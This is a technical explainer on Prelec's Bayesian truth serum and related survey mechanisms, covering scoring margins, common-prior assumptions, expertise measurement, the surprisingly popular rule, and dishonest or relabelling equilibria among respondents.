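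Suppose the Picasso lover's earlier knowledge is equivalent to about 17 observations. One more observation then raises her estimate from 10 to 15 percent. Allowing for her uncertainty about the true share, she expects to score 0.28 more by telling the truth than by lying. For the gender question, suppose people's earlier knowledge is equivalent to 10,000 observations, split evenly between men and women. One more observation then raises a woman's estimate of the share of women from 50 to 50.005 percent, and she expects to score 0.0002 more by telling the truth. If the organiser pays £100 per unit of score, the Picasso lover would expect to lose £28 by lying, and the woman two pence.

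In the limiting case where everyone knows the shares exactly, all respondents make the same prediction and every answer's information score is zero. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but so is any other pattern of answers that reproduces the known shares, and no respondent loses by changing her answer.

The size of the margin matters because real respondents want things other than a high score. *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) lists, among the assumptions behind truth serums, that respondents care only about maximising their score. Someone who finds the true answer embarrassing, or who would rather finish quickly, does not meet this assumption. The organiser can compensate by paying more per unit of score, but with a margin of two pence per hundred pounds, that soon becomes unaffordable.

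### One answer, different reasons

A worse failure occurs when people give the same answer for different reasons. Prelec's example is a survey about an art exhibition, which may be original or unoriginal. A quarter of the population are experts, and everyone initially believes there is a 25 percent chance that the exhibition is original. Among experts, 70 percent would like an original exhibition and 10 percent would like an unoriginal one. Among laymen, 10 percent would like an original exhibition and 20 percent would like an unoriginal one.

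The short survey asks only whether the respondent liked the exhibition. The long one also asks whether she is an expert, so it has four possible answers. The table gives expected information scores, in thousandths, when everyone else is honest. Logarithms are to base 2, and the choice of base affects only the scale.

| Respondent | Probability she gives to "original" | Short survey: says "liked it" | Short survey: says "disliked it" | Long survey: honest answer |
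|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who liked it | 70% | +191 | −57 | +575 |
| Expert who disliked it | 10% | −85 | +18 | +95 |
| Layman who liked it | 14% | −66 | +12 | +45 |
| Layman who disliked it | 27% | −6 | −4 | +2 |

In the short survey, a layman who liked the show should say that he disliked it. Liking it is evidence that the show is unoriginal, and unoriginal shows please fewer people overall (17.5 percent of the population, against 25 percent for original ones). He therefore lowers his estimate of the share who liked it from 19.4 to 18.6 percent. Most of the population are laymen who disliked it, and they predict 19.5 percent. So he expects "liked it" to be less common than people predict, which is the opposite of what the usual argument concludes.

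The short survey breaks the condition that people with the same signal hold the same belief. If the signal is "liked it", some people with that signal think the show is 70 percent likely to be original, and others 14 percent. In the long survey, each of the four answers corresponds to a single belief, so the theorem applies. The layman who liked the show now expects a score of +45 if he answers truthfully. His best lie is to pose as an expert who disliked it, with an expected score of +33, because such an expert's opinion of the show's originality is close to his own. The scores reward honesty about both expertise and taste, although the organiser can't check either.

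An organiser can use this repair only after working out which differences between respondents matter. Prelec assumes that signals correspond one to one with the answers on offer, but a pollster who offers "yes" and "no" can't be sure that they do. A wide spread of predictions among people who gave the same answer suggests that the question has too few options, or that the respondents began with different beliefs. In the short survey, the honest experts who liked the show predict that 23 percent of people liked it, while the honest laymen who liked it predict 19 percent.

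### Do respondents share a prior?

Respondents with the same signal make the same prediction only if they started from the same belief and revised it in the same way. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, object mainly to the second assumption. They have found a common prior applicable in many practical settings, but they know of no setting where people can reasonably be expected to hold identical beliefs after making their observations. One person may trust her own observation more than another does, or have a different idea of which answers tend to go together. Their own mechanism lets respondents update differently, as long as the answer a person observed is the one whose probability rises most relative to its prior value.

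Their case for the common prior relies on the organiser publishing a running tally of reports, which later respondents adopt as their starting belief. A one-off survey has no such tally. If it had one, the truth serum would gradually develop the gender problem, because after thousands of published answers, one more would hardly change anyone's estimate.

Lehmann disputes the assumption that respondents share a prior. Public datasets show that respondents often hold very different priors about the same quantity. The truth serum collects the data needed to check whether priors agree, because a respondent's answer and prediction together reveal something about her prior, but Lehmann found no study that had reported such a check. The blog post *pluralistic ignorance and bayesian truth serum* (2010) casts doubt on all of Prelec's assumptions for online reviews, because most products have too few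 reviews to count as a large population and the other assumptions probably require reviewers to be more rational than they are.

Cvitanić and colleagues assume a common prior in their theorems, but they don't expect respondents to give the same answer when asked to state it. In theory, an organiser could ask everyone for the prior and heavily penalise anyone whose answer differed from the rest. Cvitanić and colleagues reject this idea because most answers would probably differ, and the organiser would have to penalise nearly everybody. Some answers might differ only because people find it hard to put a prior into numbers. But a respondent who can't state the prior may also have trouble working out what others will predict from it.

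Another objection is that people often don't disagree the way the truth serum's model assumes. In the model, respondents are Bayesians with a common prior, so a respondent who could warn others that they underestimate her answer would expect them to take the warning into account, and would no longer expect them to be too low. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that real people often "foresee to disagree", which means they expect the other person's estimate to remain too high or too low even after a warning.

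When respondents have different priors, lying can have a higher expected score than honesty. Suppose a woman who likes Picasso thinks that 8 percent of people share her taste but that the public predicts 10 percent. She expects "yes" to score ln(0.08/0.10) = −0.22 and "no" to score ln(0.92/0.90) = +0.02. She therefore expects to score higher by denying that she likes him, even though she has made no mistake in reasoning.

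Disagreement among predictions can reward a false answer even when the predictions are right on average, because the score uses their geometric mean, which falls as they spread out. With a common prior worth 17 observations, someone who doesn't rank Picasso first expects about zero from an honest "no" and −0.34 from a false "yes". Suppose that half the people in each group predict a fifth of the model's percentage for "yes", and the other half predict 1.8 times that percentage. Among those who don't rank him first, the predictions are then 2 and 17 percent, instead of 9.4 percent for everyone. The arithmetic average is unchanged, but the geometric mean is 40 percent lower, so the expected score for "yes" rises to +0.17, while that for "no" hardly changes. Anyone who knew about the spread would then expect to score higher by saying "yes", whether or not she ranked Picasso first. Rare answers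 are the most vulnerable, because people can easily disagree by a factor of nine about a small percentage but not about a large one.

Economists often defend the common prior with an argument associated with John Harsanyi, that rational people with the same information would hold the same beliefs. On this view, differences in belief come from differences in information, which the model should treat as part of each person's signal. In a survey, this brings back the art-exhibition problem. If a person's signal includes everything she has read about Picasso, "yes" and "no" no longer correspond one to one with signals.

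A better defence is that honesty can be the best reply even when the prior isn't common knowledge. Prelec's list includes a weaker assumption, which is common knowledge that different signals lead to different beliefs about other people's signals. Weaver and Prelec's argument about rule benders and sticklers is similar. On a yes-or-no question, a respondent should be honest whenever she expects people to underpredict her own answer relative to the other one, and she can expect that without knowing anyone's prior exactly. Research on the false consensus effect makes this plausible for many questions. The defence is weaker for questions with many options, where her true answer must be the most underpredicted of all, and for people who think the public overestimates how many others share their answer.

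The serum can also fail when there are few respondents, and Witkowski and Parkes note that the number needed depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know. An organiser who tells respondents that honesty will earn them the most is therefore relying on conditions that nobody has checked. Lehmann calls this promise potentially untrue and cites a 2019 experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which honest respondents did not maximise their expected reward.

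## What does the score measure when everyone is honest?

When the conditions of Prelec's theorem hold and everyone is honest, the scores measure how much each respondent knew about the population. Under further assumptions, an organiser can use the scores to find experts, and even the right answer to a factual question.

### The information in an answer

In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, Bob's information score is, on average, the amount by which learning the actual shares improves Alice's forecast of his answer. As with the two buyers, an average improvement of this kind is a mutual information. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore write Bob's expected information score, before anyone learns their signals, as

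I(W; X | Y)

where W is the state of the population, X is Bob's signal and Y is Alice's. The bar means "given". To calculate the quantity, take the beliefs of someone with Alice's signal, work out the mutual information between W and X under those beliefs, and average over the signals Alice might have.

In the coin example, Alice sees tails with probability 1/4. She then knows that the coin is fair, so learning which coin it is cannot improve her forecast of what Bob saw. If she sees heads, she puts the probability that Bob saw tails at 1/6, and learning which coin it is improves her forecast by 0.22 on average. She sees heads three quarters of the time, so the average improvement overall is 0.165. This matches the average score, because respondents average +0.147 if the coin is fair and +0.182 if it always lands heads, and the mean of the two is 0.165.

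The expected prediction score is the negative of the same quantity, or −0.165 for the coin. A respondent's forecast lowers her score by the amount of information about the population that she could have learned from her peers' signals. Her answer raises her score by the amount they could have learned from hers.

### A belief that nobody reported

When α = 1 and everyone is honest, a respondent's total score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true distribution of signals, plus a constant that is the same for everyone (Prelec 2004, Theorem 3).

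To see why, take a respondent with signal *i* when the true state is *s*. Her two scores are:

Information score: Σₖ p(*k* | *s*) ln[p(*i* | *s*) / p(*i* | *k*)]

Prediction score: Σₖ p(*k* | *s*) ln[p(*k* | *i*) / p(*k* | *s*)]

Adding them brings together p(*k* | *i*) and p(*i* | *k*), and by Bayes' rule the ratio of these two is p(*k*) / p(*i*), where p(*k*) is the share that everyone expected for signal *k* before learning their own. The total is then

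ln[p(*i* | *s*) / p(*i*)] − D(p(· | *s*) ‖ p(·))

The relative entropy is the same for every respondent. The first term uses the ratio of the actual share of a respondent's signal to the share that everyone expected at the start. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals p(*s* | *i*) / p(*s*). Since p(*s*) is also the same for everyone, respondents' totals differ only through ln p(*s* | *i*), the logarithm of the probability each placed on the truth.

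If the coin is fair, respondents who see tails give the fair coin a probability of 1, and those who see heads give it 1/3. Their total scores are +0.549 and −0.549 respectively, a difference of 1.099, or ln 3.

From the totals, the organiser can work out that one group gave the truth three times as much probability as the other, although each respondent reported only one toss and a pair of percentages, not how likely the coin was to be fair. She doesn't need to know that there were two kinds of coin. She cannot tell whether the probabilities were 1 and 1/3 or, say, 0.3 and 0.1, because the constant includes the prior probability of the state, which nobody reported.

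With any other α, the terms don't combine in this way, and the totals need not rank people by their belief in the truth.

### When a high score indicates expertise

Better-informed people should give the truth more probability, and so score higher on average. We can be sure of the ranking when one signal is a *garbled* version of another, meaning that someone could produce it from the other by a random procedure, without knowing anything else about the state. By the data-processing inequality, the garbled signal carries no more information about the state than the original, so people with the garbled signal score no higher on average.

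The laymen's opinions in the art-exhibition survey are a garbled version of the experts'. Someone could imitate a layman by asking an expert, then saying "liked it" 5 percent of the time if the expert liked the show and 21.7 percent of the time if the expert didn't. This exactly reproduces the rates at which laymen like shows, which are 10 percent for original shows and 20 percent for unoriginal ones. In the long survey at α = 1, experts score 0.16 more than laymen on average, using natural logarithms.

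An individual expert can still do badly. If the show is original, 30 percent of the experts dislike it and put the chance that it is original at only 10 percent. The laymen who dislike it put the chance at 27 percent and score one point more. A single question is therefore a poor test of one person's expertise, even if all the model's assumptions hold.

On questions of taste, the score doesn't measure expertise in the subject. Suppose that, before considering their own taste, everyone expected 10 percent of people to rank Picasso first, and that 15 percent do. Everyone who says "yes" then scores 0.46 more than anyone who says "no", because the taste of those who say "yes" was a better guide to the public's taste. They needn't know anything about painting.

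For factual questions, Prelec's theorem ranks respondents by the probability they assigned to the correct answer only if the distribution of opinions contains enough information to determine that answer. Prelec has applied the method to a survey of about 2,000 philosophers. By his calculation, non-physicalists, who deny that the mind is wholly physical, assigned 1.29 times as much probability to the truth as physicalists did. This is evidence about the mind only under two assumptions that are hard to believe: that philosophers' opinions would be distributed differently depending on which side is right, and that philosophers share a prior that reflects this.

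A more modest use of the scores is to find careless respondents. Prelec models them as people who answer without consulting their own opinion, in the proportions that everyone expected beforehand, which shifts the survey's result towards the prior. Giving more weight to high-scoring answers corrects this shift, although too much weight overcorrects it. Prelec reports an unpublished study of American voters by Olsson, Bruine de Bruin, Prelec and Galesic that is consistent with this model. Among the fifth of respondents with the lowest scores, stated voting intentions poorly predicted how people later said they had voted.

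### Could another formula do the same?

Cvitanić and colleagues asked which payments can both make honesty an equilibrium for every common prior and measure expertise. They impose a condition they call *posterior locality*. When everyone is honest, payments may depend only on the probabilities that respondents gave to the true state, not on how they divided the remaining probability among the other states.

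With a single forecaster and at least three possible outcomes, a local score that rewards honesty must be logarithmic. Suppose the forecaster earns F(*q*) if she gave probability *q* to the outcome that occurred. If honesty is her best choice, she cannot gain by moving a small amount of probability from one outcome to another, so *p* × F′(*p*) must be the same for every outcome, where *p* is the probability she believes that outcome has. Then F′(*p*) = λ/*p* for some constant λ, and F is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant.

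With many respondents, each person's payment can also depend on what the others believe. Honesty and locality then guarantee only that a respondent who gave the truth more probability never earns less than one who gave it less. To obtain the logarithm, Cvitanić and colleagues also require the payments to be smooth and limit how other people's beliefs can affect the difference between two respondents' payments. That difference must then be proportional to the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two respondents gave the truth.

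The theorem leaves the organiser free to choose the scale of the payments and to add the same amount to everyone's payment. It also doesn't determine which questions to ask, because it is about what honest respondents earn, and different sets of questions might lead to the same earnings. Most importantly, an organiser who wants honest answers but doesn't want to rank respondents has no reason to insist on locality, and many other truthful mechanisms are available without it.

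The duels described earlier give another derivation that doesn't involve beliefs or honesty. Besides the two earlier requirements, it assumes that each transfer depends only on the actual share of the recipient's answer and the payer's prediction of that share, and that the same rule applies to every person and answer. Together, these conditions fix α at 1 and leave only the scale free.

### The surprisingly popular answer

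If the top scorers gave the truth the most probability, an organiser with a factual question could adopt their answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, turned this idea into a rule for combining opinions. For a yes-or-no question, the organiser collects answers and predictions as before, then selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one whose actual share exceeds the average of its predicted shares. This average is an arithmetic mean, whereas the truth serum uses a geometric mean.

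Their main example is the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but by Prelec's figures 67 percent of respondents said "yes". The average prediction was that 77 percent would, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular. People who wrongly chose Philadelphia thought that nearly everyone would agree with them, while those who said "no" expected to be in the minority. When the question was whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 64 percent said "yes" and the average prediction was 59 percent, so the rule selects "yes", which is also correct.

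To see why the rule works, suppose 90 percent of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent would say so if it were not. Respondents know both numbers but don't know which case is real, so their predictions fall between 60 and 90 percent. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60 percent, which is below the average prediction. With two possible answers, the rule works as long as more people choose an answer when it is true than when it is false, and not everyone is already certain. The first condition holds if people choose answers according to their evidence.

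An organiser might hope to do as well by asking people how confident they are. Prelec and colleagues prove that this cannot work in general, even with ideal Bayesian respondents and an unlimited number of them. They construct two questions that look the same to anyone who sees only answers and confidences:

| | Philadelphia model | Columbia model |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
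| Confidence of those who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that an organiser interpreting a vote needs to know how people would have voted if a different answer had been true, and that the respondents' predictions carry this information.

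Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of modern artworks, with groups of 20 to 51 people. The rule made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where they also measured confidence, it made 36 percent fewer errors than majority voting, 24 percent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence, and 22 percent fewer than choosing the answer with the most confident supporters, though that last difference was not statistically significant.

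The art questions show most clearly the kind of error the rule corrects. Few artworks sell for more than $30,000, and everyone knows it, so people who don't recognise a work guess low. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. Each voter had allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the majority vote counted that shared knowledge once per voter. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about a quarter of the votes was enough to judge a work expensive.

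### Where the rule fails

The improvement was 14 percent for general knowledge and 48 percent for state capitals. On most general-knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40 and 60 percent, so the rule nearly always agreed with the majority. Respondents who have no idea what others think, and therefore guess an even split, also move the rule towards the majority answer, which makes it less useful but no worse than a majority vote.

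The simple rule can break down with three or more answers, because people may underpredict several of them at once. Prelec and colleagues' version for such questions divides each answer's actual share by the share expected before anyone learned their signals, the same ratio that appears in the truth serum's total score. The organiser can recover the expected share of answer *k* from the predictions, since

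Σᵢ p(*i* | *k*) / p(*k* | *i*) = 1 / p(*k*)

For tails in the coin example, the sum is (1/2)/(1/6) + 1 = 4. Its reciprocal is 1/4, the fraction of tosses that everyone expected to be tails.

Even this version requires the people who choose an answer to give it more probability than anyone else does. Suppose the correct answer is A. One group gives A a 40 percent probability and votes for it. Another gives A 45 percent and B 55 percent, and votes for B. The second group has the higher truth-serum score because it gave the correct answer more probability, but adopting its answer would be a mistake.

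Longer lists of answers are also impractical, because ranking five candidates would require people to predict the percentage who chose each of 120 possible orderings. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) instead asks only for rankings, both as votes and as predictions, which requires a new method to combine them.

No version of the rule can find an answer that the respondents' evidence doesn't support, so if the evidence is misleading, the rule will select the wrong answer. This matters most for predictions of the future, although the rule has predicted well in at least one test. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* reports that it outperformed majority opinion, confidence-weighted votes, media experts and a statistical rating of the teams, but describes the result as exploratory and in need of replication.

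The rule looks less promising for combining the answers of language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) study a finite group of models with different accuracies and prove that the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under the surprisingly popular rule than under majority voting. This doesn't settle which rule is right more often, because an answer's average lead doesn't determine how often it wins. Ai and colleagues suggest that capable models share fewer of the biases that the rule corrects. Another likely reason for the result is that they estimate the models' predictions from how answers correlate across a whole set of questions, instead of asking the models for them. You can't tell from such averages that one particular question is misleading, whereas the people who knew about Harrisburg could see that the Philadelphia question was.

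### Finding the truth and rewarding honesty

The surprisingly popular rule and the truth serum make the same comparison for different purposes. The rule assumes that answers are honest and looks for the correct one, while the truth serum rewards people for saying what they think, whether or not they are right. Someone who believes that Philadelphia is the capital should say so under the truth serum, even though they will probably get a low score. The rule serves no purpose for the Picasso question, because the correct answer depends on who is asked.

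If an organiser chooses the surprisingly popular answer, a campaigner who wants "yes" to win could predict a very low share for "yes" to make it look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents by the truth serum to discourage this, since a false prediction lowers the campaigner's own score. Participants in their experiments instead received flat fees, prizes for matching the known answers, or nothing. The reductions in error are therefore evidence about the selection rule, not about whether truth-serum payments make people more honest.

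## Which other equilibria exist, and do they pay more?

Prelec's first theorem applies to a respondent who expects everyone else to be honest. If she expects the others to lie in a coordinated way, she may do best by joining them. Under peer prediction, buyers who all reported a high-quality experience earned more than honest buyers. The truth serum has dishonest equilibria too, but in a very large population none of them gives a higher information score than honesty. Whether honesty also pays more money depends on α.

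### Lying together

In the simplest dishonest equilibrium, everyone gives the same answer. Suppose all respondents say "yes" to the Picasso question and predict that 100 percent will say yes. The actual share equals the predicted share, so both scores are zero. A lone "no" has no clear score, because nobody else gives that answer and nobody predicts it, so the formula divides zero by zero. If the organiser counts this as a score of zero, a dissenter neither gains nor loses.

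With Radas and Prelec's fix, which changes predictions of 0 percent to 0.1 percent, the result depends on the size of the survey. Among 100 people, one "no" is 1 percent of the answers, ten times the prediction, and scores about +2.3, so everyone would want to be the dissenter. Among 10,000 people, a lone "no" scores about −2.3.

People can also randomise. If everyone privately rolls a die and says "yes" on a six, a sixth of them say yes and everyone predicts that fraction. Both answers then get an information score of zero, and nobody gains by switching. Any other probability of saying "yes" also gives an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, half the respondents are honest and the other half say the opposite of what they think. Each answer then depends on the respondent's signal, but exactly half the answers are "yes" however many people like Picasso, so everyone predicts one half and the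 information scores are again zero.

With three or more possible answers, people with two different signals can give the same answer. Suppose guests rate their stay at a hotel as great, fine or bad. The hotel is either well run or badly run, with even odds. If it is well run, 40 percent of stays are great, 40 percent fine and 20 percent bad. If it is badly run, the figures are 10, 20 and 70 percent. Now suppose everyone who had a great stay calls it "fine", and all guests account for this in their predictions. A guest who had a great stay expects an information score of +0.13 from "fine" and −0.43 from "bad". One who had a fine stay expects +0.04 and −0.30, and one who had a bad stay does best by saying "bad". Nobody gains by changing their answer as long as a lone "great" scores no more than zero.

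The guests can produce the same outcome by randomising. If everyone whose stay was great or fine tosses a coin to choose between the two words, both words come from the same mixture of guests and always earn the same score. A biased coin also works if both groups use the same bias, so this example has infinitely many equilibria. But not every merger is an equilibrium. In the art-exhibition survey, if all respondents left out whether they were experts, a layman who liked the show would do better by saying he disliked it.

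The last kind is the permutation equilibrium. In Prelec's coin example, everyone who saw heads reports "tails", everyone who saw tails reports "heads", and they all swap their predicted frequencies for the two answers. Each person's score is the same as under honesty. If the coin is fair, a person who saw tails says "heads" and earns +0.549, the same as she would earn for saying "tails" in an honest population.

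### Garbled answers and the information score

Prelec's second theorem is that, under the same conditions as the first, each respondent's expected information score is at least as high in the honest equilibrium as in any other. Kong and Schoenebeck use mutual information to prove a version for the average respondent. As before, W is the state of the population, X is one respondent's signal and Y is another's. Let X̂ be the answer that a randomly chosen respondent reports, and let Ŵ be the actual shares of respondents reporting each answer.

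1. In any equilibrium, everyone forecasts the answers that people will actually give, because the prediction score is strictly proper. If people plan to lie, the forecasts allow for it.
2. The average information score is therefore the improvement in a forecast of X̂ when someone who knows only Y learns the actual shares. Under the logarithmic rule, this improvement is the mutual information I(Ŵ; X̂ | Y).
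3. In a very large population, individual randomness averages out, so the state determines the shares. Learning the state is then at least as useful as learning the shares.
4. X̂ is a garbled version of a randomly chosen respondent's signal. By the data-processing inequality, it contains no more information about the state than the signal itself.

Together, the steps give

I(Ŵ; X̂ | Y) ≤ I(W; X̂ | Y) ≤ I(W; X | Y)

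The right-hand side is the average information score under honesty. Respondents need not all use the same strategy, because X̂ comes from a randomly chosen respondent.

The first step fails for peer prediction because its fixed table of forecasts is based on honest answers. Under the truth serum, respondents who all plan to say "yes" also predict that everyone will, so "yes" is no more common than predicted.

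*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the truth serum to train a language model and proves a similar bound. The bound holds for any answering rule that all the respondents share, whether or not the rule is an equilibrium, as long as their predictions take the rule into account. In the coin example, the average is 0.165 when everyone is honest. If each person has a one-in-ten chance of reporting the wrong side, the average falls to 0.072, and with a one-in-four chance it falls to 0.023. It reaches zero at one half, then rises again, returning to 0.165 when everyone always reports the wrong side.

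The stronger version, for each respondent and not just the average, follows from the algebra used for the first theorem. Let *r*(*s* | *j*, *k*) be the probability that someone with signal *k* would give to state *s* after learning that a randomly chosen person answered *j*. By Bayes' rule, dividing it by p(*s* | *k*) gives the actual share of answer *j* in state *s* divided by the share that people with signal *k* predicted. A respondent with signal *i* who answers *j* therefore expects an information score of

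Σₖ p(*k* | *i*) Σₛ p(*s* | *i*, *k*) ln[*r*(*s* | *j*, *k*) / p(*s* | *k*)]

By Gibbs' inequality, this is largest when *r*(*s* | *j*, *k*) equals p(*s* | *i*, *k*). The two are equal when the respondent and everyone else answer honestly, because learning that someone answered *i* is then the same as learning that she has signal *i*. So no dishonest equilibrium can give the respondent a higher score.

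For yes-or-no questions with two signals, the same formula shows that partial lying is unstable. Suppose everyone lies some of the time, but people who like Picasso still say "yes" more often than people who don't. Hearing "yes" then brings a listener's belief closer to the belief implied by the signal "yes" than hearing "no" does. The formula penalises the distance between the listener's belief and the one implied by the respondent's signal, so someone with the signal "yes" strictly prefers to say "yes". Likewise, someone with the signal "no" prefers to say "no". In a very large population, the only equilibria left are honesty, the swap, and those in which the total share of "yes" is the same in every state. With three or more signals, the argument fails because the beliefs no longer lie along a single line, and nobody has a full list of the equilibria.

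### What α does

A respondent's payment also includes the prediction score, which partly or wholly cancels the group's gain from its information scores. Averaged over all respondents, the two scores are:

Information: Σₖ *x̄*ₖ ln(*x̄*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ)

Prediction: Σₖ *x̄*ₖ ln(*ȳ*ₖ / *x̄*ₖ)

The second line is the first with its sign reversed, so

average payment = (1 − α) × average information score

This holds for any set of reports, honest or not. At α = 1, the group as a whole earns zero whatever it does. Honesty is still each person's best reply to honesty, but the respondents have no collective reason to prefer it to all saying "yes". Below 1, they do. With α at one half, honest respondents in the coin example average +0.08, and respondents who all give the same answer average zero. Above 1, honesty becomes the worst equilibrium for the group. At α = 2, honest respondents average −0.165 and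 would all be better off agreeing on one answer beforehand. (Kong and Schoenebeck put the weight on the information score instead, so in their paper honesty has the advantage when α is above 1.)

If the organiser sets α to exactly 1, the scores rank respondents by how much probability they gave to the truth, and the payments cost her nothing overall, but the group is indifferent between honesty and collusion. An α of 0.99 nearly preserves the ranking, but the group's advantage from honesty is only a hundredth of the average information score.

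### The group and the individual

The highest total does not guarantee that every person is better off. Prelec claims that honesty is best for each individual only if α is small enough. The table illustrates this difference with the hotel example, giving expected scores in thousandths for guests who already know what their own stay was like. In the merger, guests whose stay was great call it "fine".

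| Guest's stay | Information score, honesty | Information score, merger | Total at α = ½, honesty | Total at α = ½, merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | +144 | +133 | +98 | +89 |
| Fine | +42 | +35 | −20 | −25 |
| Bad | +123 | +123 | +74 | +77 |
| Average guest | +104 | +99 | +52 | +49 |

Guests who had a bad stay do slightly better under the merger. Their answer and everyone's predictions for it stay the same, so their information score doesn't change. But their forecast becomes easier, because they no longer have to predict how the other guests divide between "great" and "fine". A smaller α reduces this gain, to less than a thousandth at α = 0.1, but doesn't remove it.

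If the guests had to choose between the two equilibria before their stay, they would all choose honesty for any α below 1, because each of them would expect the average payment. Prelec's claim is therefore safest for people who haven't yet learned their signals. A group that forms after its members know their answers could include people who would rather merge.

### When honesty pays strictly more

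In an earlier paper, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, object that Prelec proves only that honesty pays at least as much as other equilibria. This would allow many of them to pay exactly the same. To rule out such ties in their own mechanism, they add a condition on the common prior, which they call *fine-grained*. For any two signals, the ratio of their predicted frequencies must not be the same for everyone. They give this example of a prior that fails the condition:

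| Predicted frequency of | By people with signal 1 | By people with signal 2 | By people with signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Signal 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Signal 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose everyone thinks that signal 2 is twice as common as signal 1. If people with either signal all report "1", anyone can recover the separate forecasts by assigning a third of the combined forecast to signal 1 and two thirds to signal 2. Kong and Schoenebeck conclude that merging these signals loses no information, so honesty cannot pay strictly more than merging them.

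The example's numbers contradict the assumption that respondents are interchangeable. If everyone thinks signal 2 is twice as common as signal 1, it must be twice as common before anyone learns their signal. But if respondents are interchangeable, Alice having signal 1 and Bob signal 2 must be as likely as the reverse. The first case has a probability of 0.2 times the frequency of signal 1, and the second has a probability of 0.2 times the frequency of signal 2, so the two signals would have to be equally common.

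No other choice of numbers avoids the problem. If the ratio between two signals is the same for everyone, Bayes' rule implies that they lead to the same predictions about other people. For example, the survey might treat "great stay, odd room number" and "great stay, even room number" as separate signals even though room numbers have nothing to do with how well the hotel is run. Prelec's condition that signals be impersonally informative already excludes such pairs, so the fine-grained condition adds nothing for the truth serum.

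Mytsyk and colleagues prove a strict result without it. They assume that different signals lead to different beliefs about the population, and show that the average information score is strictly lower than under honesty whenever two signals can produce the same answer. The average can equal the honest one only if each answer reveals the signal behind it. For example, if there are more answers than signals, people with the same signal can split between two answers that nobody else uses, and the average still ties with honesty. If there are as many answers as signals, only the relabellings tie.

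Cvitanić and colleagues also claim that honesty and its relabellings are the only strict equilibria of the truth serum when nobody randomises. This seems to depend on how the organiser scores an answer that nobody else gives or predicts. In the hotel merger, a guest who deviated by saying "great" would again produce zero divided by zero. If the organiser awards her zero, every guest strictly prefers to keep to the merger, because each expects a positive information score from it. The merger is then a strict equilibrium too.

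### Why relabelling cannot be beaten

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the organiser doesn't know the prior, no payment rule can make honesty pay strictly more than a relabelling under every prior. The tie between honesty and relabelling is therefore not specific to Prelec's formula.

Suppose the organiser is dealing with one of two populations but doesn't know which. In population A, the coin is either fair or always lands heads, as in Prelec's example, while in population B it is either fair or always lands tails. Everyone in each population knows which coins are possible.

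Suppose the people in A are honest and the people in B swap the two answers. Someone in A who sees heads reports "heads" and predicts that 5/6 of the others will too. Someone in B who sees tails also reports "heads" and makes the same prediction. The two populations send the organiser the same reports with the same probabilities, so any rule based on those reports pays them the same on average. By the same argument, honest people in B earn as much as swappers in A.

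Now suppose that some rule always paid honesty strictly more than swapping. Then:

honesty in A > swapping in A = honesty in B > swapping in B = honesty in A

Honesty in A would pay more than honesty in A, which is impossible. With more than two answers, a relabelling may have to be repeated several times before every label returns to where it started. If "great" becomes "fine", "fine" becomes "bad" and "bad" becomes "great", this takes three rounds. The chain of inequalities is then longer but ends in the same contradiction.

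The comparison also shows that relabelling must be an equilibrium. A swapper in B has the same options as an honest person in A and the same beliefs about the reports she will face, so if honesty is a strict equilibrium under every prior, the swap is too.

The proof holds whatever the organiser asks for, because the two populations could send identical reports even if she collected predictions, confidence ratings or essays. She could favour honesty in A by giving everyone a bonus when more than half the answers are "heads", but the same bonus would reward swapping in B. To do better she needs to know something about the prior, for instance that no coin always lands tails.

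The theorem guarantees that relabelling scores at least as well as honesty under at least one prior. In the truth serum, the two tie under every prior because the formula treats all labels alike. The usual definition of a strongly truthful mechanism therefore exempts permutation equilibria.

### Would anyone relabel?

Kong and Schoenebeck think these equilibria can safely be ignored. They call them "unnatural" and "risky", since everyone must agree on the same relabelling and expect the others to keep to it. Relabelling also saves no work, because a respondent must work out what she thinks before she can report something else. Agreeing that everyone will say "yes" saves her that effort, but it pays less when α is below 1.

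On a yes-or-no question, the Picasso lover expects to score 0.28 more by telling the truth than by lying if the others are honest, and 0.28 less if they have all swapped. She should therefore be honest whenever she thinks an honest population is more likely than a swapped one. Without a prior agreement, she has little reason to think otherwise. But if she gives the swap a probability of even one quarter, her expected gain from honesty is halved.

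The case for ignoring relabelling is weakest for questions with two answers. Three answers can be relabelled in five ways and four in 23, so people would have to specify which one they meant. Two answers can be relabelled in only one way, and the message "say the opposite" is enough to arrange it. The group earns the same as it would by being honest, which matters if its members have another reason to mislead the organiser. Suppose most employees of a firm pad their expenses and all of them know it. If everyone swaps their answer, padding will look like a minority habit in the survey, and the truth serum will pay them as much as if they had been honest. If everyone denied padding instead, they would earn less for any α below 1.

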